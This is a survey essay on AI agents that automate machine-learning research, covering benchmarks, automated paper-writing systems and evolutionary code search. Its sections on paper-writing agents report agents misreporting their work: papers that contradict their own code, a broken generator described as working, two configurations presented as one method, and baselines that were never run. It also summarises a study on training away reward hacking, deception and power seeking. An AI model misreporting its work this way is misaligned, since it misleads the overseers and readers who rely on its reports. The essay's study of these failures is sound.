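Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) designed the benchmark *Agent^2 RL-Bench* around reinforcement learning. They argue that supervised fine-tuning alone does well on existing benchmarks, and that these benchmarks therefore reveal little about whether agents can build a system that learns by interacting with an environment. Their benchmark has six tasks at three levels, starting with static training against fixed rules. The agent has to design, write and run the whole training pipeline.

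When agents do have a choice, they usually use supervised learning. PostTrainBench is the clearest example, and the perfect Sokoban submissions in AI4AI-Bench are another. Imitation was also the better engineering decision for Sokoban, because a program can compute the optimal moves in a small puzzle. Imitation would not be possible on a task with no source of good demonstrations.

*InnovatorBench* includes tasks on building, filtering and augmenting data, as well as on designing losses and rewards. The researchers took the tasks from published papers, removed each paper's main idea from the code and asked the agent to beat the published solution. A baseline scores about 0 and the published solution about 80. The language models struggled with the algorithm tasks but showed promise where the work was mainly writing code, as it tends to be in data tasks.

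Changing the loss can be delicate because a mistake in it affects every update, unlike a few bad training examples among thousands. One of the tasks addresses a problem in GRPO, where a language model may concentrate on a few answers too early and stop trying alternatives. GRPO limits the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. The published solution raises only the upper limit, to 1 + ε + δ. With ε = 0.2, the loss stops raising the probability of a token that started at 1% once it reaches 1.2%. With δ = 0.08, that limit becomes 1.28%, which lets unlikely tokens become slightly more probable. The task's score multiplies a measure of accuracy by a measure of how varied the model's outputs remain, so an agent gets little credit for improving one and ruining the other.

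### RSIBench-Data: the same trainer for everyone

In Meng and colleagues' benchmark, agents can't choose the training method. They submit examples, and a fixed program uses them to train a Qwen model with 35 billion weights. The program uses LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. The agents can still adjust a few settings, so differences between them come mainly, but not entirely, from the data. Each run is limited to 16 hours and $500 in training costs. Every agent uses Claude Opus 4.8 to generate demonstrations.

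Four agents each attempted six benchmarks once. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 ran in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra ran in Codex. The table gives the lowest and highest scores after training.

| Benchmark | Untrained | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in real software) | 12% | 33% | 46% (Opus 4.8) |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 7% | 5% | 22% (Sonnet 5) |
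| SWE-bench Pro (harder software tasks) | 0% | 1% | 9% (Sol) |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 61% | 52% | 65% (Sol) |
| AIME 2026 (competition maths) | 30% | 33% | 53% (Sol) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 1% | 6% | 20% (Sol) |

Data decisions can help a lot, but they can also do harm. In four of the 24 runs, the trained model did worse than the untrained one. No agent was best on every benchmark. Opus 4.8 had the best result on SWE-bench Verified but the worst on a multilingual version of the task.

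The form of the training examples can matter as much as their subject. On SWE-bench Verified, models trained on only the final action of each session scored 39% during the search, compared with 8% for models trained on every turn. Some training settings also differed, but they are unlikely to explain the whole 31-point gap.

Agents had mixed success at learning from their results. In 14 of the 24 runs, a later dataset beat the first valid one. In the other ten, the first was still the best. If the order of attempts didn't matter, the first would be best in only about six runs, since a typical run had four or five valid attempts.

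Meng and colleagues also emphasise that, of the 23 runs that continued after reaching their best score, 18 ended with a worse attempt and five only matched the best. This is less damning than it sounds, because by definition no later attempt can beat the best one. A search that stops only when it runs out of improvements will usually end below its best score, and the agents could still submit their best model.

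Improvement can also come suddenly. On AIME, the untrained model scored 30%, and models trained on Sonnet 5's first eight valid datasets scored 15% or less. The model trained on the ninth scored 55%. Repeated small revisions had evidently not fixed the problem with the data, but a different approach did. By contrast, Sol's score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 3% to 9% over several rounds, a gain of six tasks out of 100, and some of the steps were a single task.

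In a separate experiment, Meng and colleagues had Kimi K2.6 build data to improve itself on SWE-bench Pro. Before this training, the model solved 33% of the tasks. Training on the first dataset to get a score lowered this to 8%, because the agent's conversion code had dropped the results of tool calls from the examples. Later datasets reached 21%. The agent then trained the model on a single 39-token example for one step at a negligible learning rate. This should have left the model almost unchanged, but it scored 22%. The remaining gap of 11 points may therefore have little to do with the data, and could come from chance or a difference in how the two versions of the model ran.

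### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) let agents change both the data and the training objective. At Anthropic, they set teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to work on ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in small open models. Each agent repeatedly proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor and sent it to a separate evaluator. Each team had up to 48 hours. The agents were not allowed to use answers written by Claude or any larger model, and a monitor checked their code for this before each run.

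A method's score for each behaviour is the share of the gap it closes between the untrained model and a perfect result. The score is a geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, so a method must improve every benchmark to score above zero. The evaluator also rejects methods that make the model significantly worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed by the best method |
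|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the material it processes | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect its answer | 60% |
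| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The improvements extended beyond the benchmarks that guided the search. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

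Chen, Wen and Kirchner also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours per idea. The ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents' best methods closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, compared with 20% for the average human idea. But this compares the best of many agent attempts with a typical human idea. Claude's method was 20% better than the best human idea on deception.

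The human researchers were also at a disadvantage because they never got to test their ideas. An agent that scored zero could see which benchmark had failed and try again, and a team of agents made roughly 150 attempts. The comparison therefore shows the value of easily repeated experiments more than the quality of the agents' ideas. Still, starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results, so their own ideas were not holding them back.

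### Did the winning methods change the data or the objective?

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), a version of the study on Anthropic's website, sorts all 1,601 proposed methods by main technique. Supervised fine-tuning was the main technique in 56%, preference training such as DPO in 28%, and self-distillation, where a model learns from its own outputs, in 14%. Two methods used reinforcement learning, which is hard to fit into half an hour. Most methods combined examples from templates, public datasets and the model's own answers. Methods with larger datasets did not generally score higher.

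The winning method against deception was mainly a change to the data. It used the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss and trained only the attention parts of the layers. The agent asked the model simple questions without pressure and recorded its answers. It then added pressure to the questions, such as an offer of a tip for a pleasing reply, and trained the model to give the same answers. Some examples came in pairs that differed only in whether a planted statement was true. The model had to correct the false statement and accept the true one, so it could not succeed by contradicting everything. The best human proposal had the same core idea but lacked these pairs.

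For sycophancy, changing the data was not enough. Chen, Wen and Kirchner repeated the search with different restrictions and recorded the best score from each run.

| What the agents could change | Gap closed |
|---|---|
| Data from public sources only, with ordinary supervised fine-tuning | 6.0% |
| Any permitted data, with ordinary supervised fine-tuning | 4.5% |
| Any permitted data, plus an objective based on KL divergence | 18.7% |
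| Anything the main study allowed | 26.4% |

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(t) log(p(t)/q(t))

Here p(t) is the probability that a frozen copy of the model gives to token t, and q(t) is the probability from the model in training. Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model on one token at each position, while the KL term can train it on the frozen copy's probabilities for all possible tokens. The unrestricted winner also used activation steering, which shifts a network's internal signals as it runs. The agent steered the frozen copy away from sycophancy and then trained the model to match it. This improves the training targets and also changes the objective, so it falls between the two categories.

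Chen, Wen and Kirchner conclude that the objective mattered more than the data in this case. They base this on one run per restriction, and the scoring exaggerates the difference. Ordinary fine-tuning with public data closed 41% of the gap on a benchmark about feedback, compared with 68% for the unrestricted winner, but its geometric mean was very low because it barely improved another benchmark.

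Data alone achieved much more with a stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training, and it could change only the training examples. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it closed 65% of the gap across all ten failures with roughly 2,400 examples, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This comparison favours Sonnet, because its result comes from the same automated audit that guided its search. The early version had also had some alignment training, so it did not have to learn good behaviour from scratch from the 2,400 examples.

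## What do paper-writing agents alter in their experiments?

Agents that write research papers choose their own questions, which partly determines what they change. They also describe the change in prose, so readers can compare the description with the code that produced the results, and the two often differ.

### From idea to reviewed paper

The best-known paper-writing agent is The AI Scientist, which the company Sakana AI built with several universities. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026) describes its four phases. First, a language model proposes ideas in a field a person has chosen, each with a hypothesis and an experimental plan. It searches a database of papers and discards ideas that closely resemble published work. Second, it writes and runs the code, plots the results and takes notes. Third, it fills in a blank conference template section by section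 and looks for papers to cite. Finally, an automated reviewer writes five reviews of the paper and combines them into a decision.

The automated reviewer is lenient. Lu and colleagues tested it on 2025 submissions to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. It accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected, and rejected 17% of those that the conference had accepted. In an earlier experiment at NeurIPS, another leading conference, human reviewers accepted 17% of rejected papers and rejected 52% of accepted ones. Both the automated and human reviewers have a balanced accuracy of 66%, but acceptance by the automated reviewer is weaker evidence that a paper is good.

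### Working with and without a template

Sakana AI's first version, *The AI Scientist* (2024), starts from code written by people, such as a simple script that trains nanoGPT, a small language model. The agent plans up to five experiments and carries them out in order, editing the same code each time. If a run crashes, the agent has four attempts to repair it.

A template limits an agent's research from the start. It comes with a dataset, a network and a training loop, so the easiest ideas to test are edits to one of these. The agent can change the learning-rate schedule, add a layer or put another term in the loss. But to study image classifiers when its template trains another kind of model, it would need a different template, which a person would have to write. And if the template's network is small, a method that only helps large models would look useless.

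*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) removed the templates. The agent starts with a proposal resembling a paper's abstract and writes its own code in four stages. It gets a prototype working, tunes the hyperparameters, runs the main research, and then removes or varies parts of the method to see which ones matter. At each stage it searches a tree of program versions, much as AIDE does, and a language model picks the version for the next stage. The early tuning provides a reasonable baseline for judging a new idea, although the idea may need its own hyperparameters.

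Lu and colleagues show the search tree from one run without a template. The agent tested whether slowing down learning in certain weights would stop a classifier from relying on shortcuts, such as recognising a digit by its colour instead of its shape. This changes the learning rule, but most of the other edits they describe concern the data. The agent built a set of coloured digits, balanced the combinations of colour and digit, and added two further image datasets. These edits gave the idea a better test but were not meant to improve training themselves, so a count of edits by kind would wrongly suggest that the project was mainly about data.

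### The paper that passed peer review

Yamada and colleagues submitted three papers written by the new version to an ICLR 2025 workshop on negative results. One scored well enough for acceptance. That paper is about whether an extra term in the loss can help a network handle new combinations of familiar parts.

The task is to calculate the value of short expressions such as 3+4 or 7*2. The network is an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads one symbol at a time and updates an internal memory called the hidden state. The paper defines a penalty C on changes in the hidden state:

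C = (1/(T − 1)) Σ ‖hₜ₊₁ − hₜ‖²

total loss = prediction loss + λC

Here hₜ is the hidden state after symbol t, T is the number of symbols, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The hypothesis was that smaller changes would make the network more likely to build its answer from the parts of the expression.

The agent trained a model on 1,000 expressions for 30 passes through the data and tested it on 200. It usually set λ, the weight on the penalty it had added to the objective, to 0.1. The paper reports about 84% accuracy on the test expressions without the penalty. Larger values of λ reduced C as intended, but accuracy did not improve and sometimes fell. Expressions with more operators were harder with or without the penalty.

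Yamada and colleagues read the code and found that it applied the penalty to the input embeddings instead of the hidden states. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a symbol before the LSTM reads it. Suppose the embeddings of 3, + and 4 are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The squared differences between neighbours are 2 and 1, so their mean, C, is 1.5 and adds 0.15 to the loss at λ = 0.1. C is zero only if all three symbols have the same embedding, which would leave the network unable to distinguish them. The network can also lower C without learning anything useful. If it shrinks every embedding to a tenth of its size, C falls to a hundredth of its value, and the next layer can compensate with weights ten times as large. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the method described in the paper.

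The paper also describes the test expressions as new to the network, but the code produced training and test sets that overlapped by about 57%. If that means 57% of the test expressions appeared in training, a network that had memorised all of those could score 84% overall while getting only 63% of the new ones right. The paper misreports some settings too, such as a dropout rate of 0.2 when the code used 0.3.

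The workshop reviewers gave the paper scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10. They asked for a better explanation of why penalising changes in the hidden state should help, although the code had never run this method.

The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, compared with 32% for the main conference. At the workshop's rate, about two of every three typical papers would be accepted, and The AI Scientist had one of its three accepted. People had also chosen the three ideas from about 40, run each several times and picked the best paper for each idea. They did not edit the papers, and they withdrew the accepted one as agreed in advance. They judged none of the three good enough for the main conference.

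One of the two rejected papers studies how incorrect labels affect a classifier's confidence, so its experiments change the data. The other investigates failures in pest detection and possible remedies, a topic too broad to place in one category. Three papers that people selected to suit a workshop can't show which kind of change the system usually makes.

### What kinds of papers do agents write?

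Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) present a larger collection in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* They gave three agents short guidelines and 13 computer science topics, from computer vision to compiler optimisation. Each agent wrote three papers per topic, 117 in total.

Two kinds of automated review scored the papers from 0 to 10. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer read only the text, while in the other review the same three agents read every paper along with its code and logs. Zhang and colleagues then inspected all the papers themselves.

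| | Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | Codex with GPT-5.4 | Kimi Code with K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers presenting a new method | 46% | 13% | 79% |
| Empirical studies | 46% | 87% | 10% |
| Benchmarks | 8% | 0% | 10% |
| Average score, text only | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Average score, with code and logs | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Papers with too few experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Papers that disagree with their own code or results | 31% | 5% | 77% |

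Zhang and colleagues judged that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading conference. On text alone, Claude Code's papers appear to match human submissions to ICLR, which averaged 5.42 when weighted by the acceptance rate. But the text-only reviewer barely distinguishes good papers from bad ones. It gave accepted ICLR papers 5.59 and rejected ones 5.34, while human reviewers gave them 6.54 and 5.02.

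All three agents scored lower when reviewers had the code and logs. The size of the drop is hard to interpret because different reviewers did the scoring with and without these files. A fairer comparison would use the same reviewer for both.

The categories in the table describe how a paper is presented, so a method paper might introduce a loss, a layer or a way of choosing data. The table also shows that agents differ in whether they claim to have built something. Kimi Code typically presented a named system, as in "VAST: Velocity-Adaptive Spatially-varying Timesteps". Codex tended to pose questions, such as "How Much Signal Is in Early Training Trajectories?", which an agent can answer without improving a model.

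Kimi Code claimed the most methods and had the least reliable papers. Of its 39 papers, 31 presented a method and 30 did not match their own files, so at least 22 did both. It planned 13 experiments per paper, more than twice as many as Codex, but finished in about four hours, compared with seven for Codex and 13 for Claude Code. It evidently planned more work than it was prepared to do. More computing power would not necessarily help. When Zhang and colleagues reran Codex on faster processors, its average score fell from 4.51 to 4.26.

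### Shadow evaluations: the same question as a human team

Agents that choose their own topics may choose poor ones, so Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) assigned the topics in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and gave each to an agent. The agents could not look up the answers, and the submissions' authors reviewed the results. Claude Opus 4.8, running in a scaffold called OpenClaw, had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional money for graphics processors.

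The first question was whether researchers can separate a language model's persona into traits and control them by changing its weights. The agent fine-tuned models of up to 14 billion weights on text in five styles: formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical. It treated each run's weight changes as a direction and compared the directions. The trained models differed mainly in their training examples, so the agent changed the data and then did arithmetic on the weights.

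The agent then compared its method with activation steering. Changing the weights gave no better control when the training budgets were equal. David Africa, who co-wrote the original study, criticised the choice of traits and how the agent measured them. The agent had trained the model on text full of words typical of a trait, and the main score counted such words, so a high score might only mean that the model had picked up the vocabulary.

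The second question concerned TabPFN, a network that classifies new rows of a table using labelled examples supplied in the same input. The agent had to detect when new data had shifted enough to make the network less accurate, without knowing the correct labels. It tried several signals from inside the network, including the network's attention to the labelled examples, and none worked. From this it concluded that no internal signal would help. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original study, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

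The agent's replacement compares the network's confidence on old and new data and raises an alarm if the difference is too large. Nguyen found that this largely repeated existing methods. The replacement separated harmful changes from harmless ones with a score of 0.76 on artificial shifts and 0.60 on real ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The agent built a monitor around a finished network and did not change how the network learns.

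The original authors gave the first paper 2 out of 6 and the second 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents did much better at the engineering, running hundreds of experiments, repairing crashing machines and compiling complete papers. People had to fix a bug in the scaffold, extend the original deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing, but they did not help with the experiments.

The agents gave up on their best ideas too early. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but chose a method after five. Both agents spent less than half their model budget. Their automated reviews repeatedly recommended rejection and raised many of the same problems as the human reviewers, but the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of trying a new approach. A rerun of the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex also made no novel contribution, although it did test the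 method on a real shifted dataset.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an agent had written them. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, two of the researchers acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in the debate about self-improving AI, which could have influenced the study. The detailed criticisms are still informative because they concern choices of data and measurement that other experts can check.

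*Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) makes a similar comparison on a larger scale, with 456 agent runs based on 152 ICLR papers. It finds that agents frequently miss the human authors' key decisions. But an agent can still find a good solution that differs from the human one.

### ResearchGym: one success in 15 runs

In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) took five papers from 2025 conferences and removed each paper's method from its code, but kept the data, the tests and the older methods it had been compared with. An agent using GPT-5 tried each task three times, with 12 hours and $10 for model use per attempt. It beat the best older method on the main test in only one of the 15 runs.

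That run also beat the published method. The task was to explain a network's predictions from time series, for example by showing which measurements led it to a diagnosis. A standard approach is integrated gradients, which gradually changes the input from a neutral baseline to its actual values and adds up each measurement's effect on the output. The agent made four changes:

- It explained the margin by which the predicted class beats its rivals, instead of that class's score alone. A measurement that raises every class's score equally then gets no credit.
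- It averaged the explanations over several noisy copies of the input.
- It smoothed the result over time.
- It set negative values to zero.

These changes are all to an explicit algorithm that analyses a network after it has been trained, so they fall outside the five categories. The agent scored 0.589 on one version of the main metric, compared with 0.463 for the published method and 0.448 for the best older one. On a second version, it scored 0.525, below both the published method (0.602) and the older one (0.573). Whether the agent improved on these methods overall depends on which version matters more.

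On the other tasks, the agents often changed how a model learns. Garikaparthi and colleagues found that the ideas from different runs varied little within each task.

| Task | What most runs proposed | Closest kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Learning new classes without forgetting old ones | A penalty on changing weights that mattered for earlier classes | Learning rule |
| Matching images and text when the queries change | Further training at test time to make the matches more confident | Learning rule |
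| Reinforcement learning from stored experience | Replaying experiences near critical decisions more often | Data |
| Splitting materials-science text into tokens | Hand-written rules that keep chemical names whole | Data |

The agents gave these methods different names, which made them look more varied than they were. Changing the learning rule did not improve results either. On the first task, the best of the three runs reached 80.4% accuracy, while the older method supplied with the code reached 86.8%. For the materials-science paper, human researchers had scraped thousands of documents to build a new dataset, and no agent attempted anything similar.

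To test whether the agents lacked ideas, Garikaparthi and colleagues told them the main idea of each published method. On the first task, an agent implemented the idea and reached 78.5%, still below the older method, so knowing what to change was not enough, as on InnovationEval.

### When the paper and the code disagree

A paper can describe a method that had no part in producing its results. In one ResearchGym run, an agent that had been given a hint set out to train a generator of artificial experiences for reinforcement learning. The generator never produced any, and the buffer meant to hold them stayed empty. The agent still said its pipeline was in a "strong state". Its final score was 71, while the published method scored 4,101. The low score signaled a problem, but if the rest of the system had worked well, readers could have credited the generator with a good result.

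Agents sometimes report results from several methods as if they came from one. In another run, Claude Code used one configuration to find text for an image and another to find images for a text. Each scored about 79% on its own task and 0.1% on the other. The agent reported both 79% scores as the results of a single method.

Zhang and colleagues checked for numbers that don't match the experiment's output and for methods or settings that don't match the code. Their percentages combine the two, but the consequences differ. If a number is wrong, the agent may still have tested the method, and the correct result may be in the logs. But when the code lacks part of the method, an accurate number still describes a different method from the one in the paper. Some of Kimi Code's papers even reported baselines that it had never run.

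An honest agent can also leave it unclear what it actually changed in an experiment. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that their agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments, and the agents supplied code to reproduce every result. Yet Nguyen could not tell which detector had produced one of the TabPFN tables, because the main text described an existing statistical test and the appendix described a single threshold on the difference in confidence.

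One useful check is to rerun the experiment with the same random seed but without the supposed improvement. In the experiment with the empty buffer, the score should stay the same, which would show that the generator had no effect. This check would not have caught the mistake in the workshop paper, because its penalty did influence training. Someone had to read the code to notice that the penalty acted on the wrong part of the network.

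## What algorithms and objectives has evolutionary code search produced?

A paper-writing agent can describe a method that its code never ran. Evolutionary code search leaves less room for this mistake, because its output is the program that earned the score. A person supplies a working program, marks the regions that may change and writes a function that scores any version. A language model then rewrites the marked regions again and again:

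```
population = [starting program and its score]
repeat until the budget runs out:
    parent, examples = pick from population, favouring high scores
    edit  = language_model(task, parent, examples, their scores)
    child = parent with the edit applied inside the marked regions
    score = evaluate(child)
    add child and its score to population
return the best program
```

The main difference between evolutionary code search and autoresearch is that evolutionary search stores a population of programs, while autoresearch only builds on its current script. A weaker program stays available, and a later edit may turn it into the best one. The scoring function can time a piece of code, run a simulation or train a model. If it trains a model, the search usually discards the weights and keeps only the code and its score.

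### Lion and FunSearch

The first searches for training algorithms written as programs did not use language models. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) wrote AdamW as a short program and changed it at random. Each mutation inserted a statement, deleted one or altered one of its arguments, and statements could use 45 mathematical functions. Each search generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs, but most duplicated earlier ones, which left 20,000 to 30,000 to test by using them to train small models.

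The best-known result is an update rule called Lion. For a weight w with gradient g, it is

w ← w − η (sign(0.9m + 0.1g) + λw)

m ← 0.99m + 0.01g

where m is a running average of past gradients, η the learning rate and λ the weight decay. Lion stores one running average where AdamW stores two, which saves memory, and apart from weight decay it moves every weight by the same amount.

The search did more than tune constants. When Chen and colleagues restricted it to changing the constants in AdamW, it did clearly worse on the small test tasks, even with four times the computing power. In a large image-and-text model, replacing the optimizer Adafactor with Lion raised accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image test, from 85.7% to 88.3%. The gains were smaller for language models, and on some large datasets Lion and AdamW did not differ significantly.

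Researchers simplified the winning program by hand to get the short rule above. After statements that had no effect were removed, the program still clipped the gradient, took its arcsine and contained the steps m = 0.101g + 0.899v and v = −0.109g + 1.109m. Substituting the first step into the second gives a new v of 0.003g + 0.997v, which is an ordinary running average. The researchers also dropped the unnecessary functions before publishing the rule.

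Searching by random mutation takes many tests. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) leaves it out of its experiments because each test in reinforcement learning usually requires a computationally demanding simulation. A language model can propose edits that are more likely to make sense than random ones. Google DeepMind's FunSearch, which appeared in *Nature* in January 2024, used a language model to rewrite a single Python function.

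According to Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) in *AlphaEvolve*, FunSearch handled only 10 to 20 lines of code, drew millions of samples from the language model and had to score each program within 20 minutes on one ordinary processor. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, can rewrite hundreds of lines in any programming language with thousands of samples. Its tests can run for hours on specialised chips, so it can score a program by training a model.

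### AlphaEvolve at Google

AlphaEvolve's most prominent result for machine learning is a faster kernel for training Gemini, Google's language model. The kernel multiplies large matrices by cutting them into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the matrices' shape and the chip. AlphaEvolve rewrote the rule that picks the tile size. Novikov and colleagues guided the search with half of the matrix shapes they had collected and tested the result on the other half. The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' rule did, and Gemini's training time fell by 1%.

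These two figures imply that the kernel took up roughly 5% of the training time. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast takes 19% less time, and 19% of 5% is about 1%. Even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only about 5%, which illustrates why the gains from systems changes are limited.

AlphaEvolve also sped up FlashAttention, a widely used way of computing attention. It edited low-level code that a compiler had already optimised, making the attention kernel run 32% faster. The speedup applies to running a trained model, not to training one. Automatic checks compared the new code with the old on random inputs, and experts then confirmed that the new code was correct for all inputs.

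The third project was a formula for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres:

score = −(c + m + c/m + m/c)

Here c is the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m is the share of its free memory. The scheduler favours the machine with the highest score. A machine scores −3 if the job would use half of its free processor capacity and half of its free memory. It scores −10.1 if the job would use 90% of the free processor capacity and 10% of the free memory, because this would leave memory that few other jobs could use. The formula recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources, and it had been in use for over a year when Google DeepMind publicly announced *AlphaEvolve* in 2025. Google preferred the formula to a deep reinforcement learning approach because it performed better and engineers could read it, debug it and predict its behaviour.

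| What AlphaEvolve rewrote | Reported gain | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for choosing tile sizes | Kernel 23% faster, Gemini training time 1% shorter | Systems |
| Attention code | Kernel 32% faster | Systems |
| Data-centre scheduling formula | 0.7% of computing resources recovered | Systems, outside the training code |
| Arithmetic circuit in a Google chip | Unnecessary bits removed | Hardware |
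| Program that learns matrix-multiplication schemes | Schemes with fewer multiplications | Learning rule and settings |

The last row shows that AlphaEvolve can change a learning rule, although it did not change Gemini's. The starting program used gradient descent to find ways to multiply small matrices with fewer multiplications. AlphaEvolve replaced the optimizer Adam with AdamW, added noise to the gradients and put new terms in the loss. Because the program has to end with exact values, one of these terms penalises each number's distance from the nearest whole or half number, so 0.4 incurs a penalty of 0.1. Novikov and colleagues got worse results when they let AlphaEvolve rewrite only the loss than when it could edit the whole file.

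Google has since reported mostly systems changes. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update from May, describes AlphaEvolve as a regular tool for designing the company's next chips. AlphaEvolve took two days to find better rules for what to keep in a cache, a task that had previously taken people months. Other edits cut the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes by 20% and the storage that compiled software needs by nearly 9%. The update gives no new figure for Gemini's training time.

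Some customers report larger gains. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models and improved the model's quality. Faster code alone would normally leave quality unchanged, so Klarna probably changed something else, but the update does not identify the edits. Google Cloud customers first got access to AlphaEvolve through a private preview (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025), and it became generally available in July 2026.

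### DiscoPOP's preference loss

In other projects, the search edited the objective itself. Lu and colleagues tested about 100 candidate preference losses, including one that beat DPO on one benchmark and lost to it on another. They recommend a different loss, which they call DiscoPOP, because it did consistently well on tasks outside the search.

Write x for βΔ, the quantity inside the ordinary preference loss. That loss, −log σ(x), is the same as log(1 + e^(−x)). DiscoPOP mixes it with an exponential loss:

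L = (1 − w) log(1 + e^(−x)) + w e^(−x), where w = σ(x/0.05)

The weight w switches quickly from 0 to 1 as x passes zero. DiscoPOP is therefore almost identical to DPO when the model clearly favours the rejected response, and only the exponential part remains when it clearly favours the preferred one.

| x | DPO loss | DiscoPOP loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.313 | 1.313 |
| −0.1 | 0.744 | 0.787 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.847 |
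| 0.1 | 0.644 | 0.874 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.368 |

The DPO loss always falls as x rises, but DiscoPOP's loss rises when x is between about −0.12 and 0.07. Training starts at x = 0, where the slope pushes the model towards the rejected response. Lu and colleagues found this surprising and suggest it might help by adding randomness or changing the order in which the model learns from the pairs.

It can also do harm, because the search used a β of 0.05 throughout and found a loss suited to that setting. Since x is βΔ, the model must reach a Δ of about 1.4 to get over the hump when β is 0.05, but about 7.2 when β is 0.01. In a test with β at 0.01, a model that was supposed to write positive film reviews got stuck writing mostly negative ones. Training collapsed when β was 2.5 or higher.

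DiscoPOP's gains over DPO were modest. On the benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0, the model trained with DiscoPOP won 13.2% of comparisons with GPT-4, against 11.2% for DPO. With standard errors of about one point each, chance could explain the difference. The scores corrected for answer length, 14.8% and 12.8%, are stronger evidence of a gain. However, a publicly released DPO model scored 14.7% on the same measure. DPO was slightly ahead on summarisation.

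### Eureka's reward functions

In reinforcement learning, the reward function is the objective. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write reward functions for simulated robots. People supplied the simulator, task descriptions and a fitness score, such as whether the robot succeeded. The update rule was PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with settings that people had tuned for human-written rewards.

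For each task, the researchers ran five searches of five rounds, with 16 candidate rewards per round. After the first round, GPT-4 received the best reward from the previous round and a record of how the value of each of its terms had changed during training. A term whose value hardly changed, for example, might need a different scale.

One of the rewards teaches a robot hand to turn an object to a target angle:

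R = 0.5e^(−30d) + 0.3e^(−10f) − 0.2p

where d measures how far the object is from the target angle, f is the distance from the nearest fingertip to the object, and p is a penalty for spinning. The first version simply added f, so it paid the hand for keeping its fingers away from the object. GPT-4 later changed this term to reward closeness and added the penalty.

The penalty is also odd because it is largest just above its threshold and almost disappears at high speeds. It is zero up to a speed v of 0.5 and e^(−5(v − 0.5)) above that. A person can spot this by reading the code, but the search does not select against it if the trained robot still scores well.

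Eureka's rewards matched or beat human-written ones on 24 of 29 tasks (the paper's headline 83%), with an average normalised improvement of 52%. PPO and its settings stayed fixed, so the gain came from the change in objective.

### ShinkaEvolve's load-balancing loss

A mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The router may send nearly all tokens to the same experts, so developers add a load-balancing loss to the usual training loss.

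Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, used evolutionary search to improve this loss. The starting point was the global-batch loss behind some of the most popular open language models. For one layer with N experts, the evolved version is

L = N Σ fᵢPᵢ + 0.1 s Σ max(0, τ − fᵢ)

where fᵢ is how often the router selects expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability it gives that expert. The first part is the original loss. The second part is new and acts only on experts whose selection frequency falls below τ. With 64 experts, τ is 0.001. The factor s ranges from 0.5, when the router spreads its probabilities evenly, to 1.5, when it concentrates them on one expert.

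The new part addresses a gap in the original loss, which can be low even if a few experts receive almost no tokens. It is also small, never exceeding 0.01, while the original part is at least 1 when the load is even.

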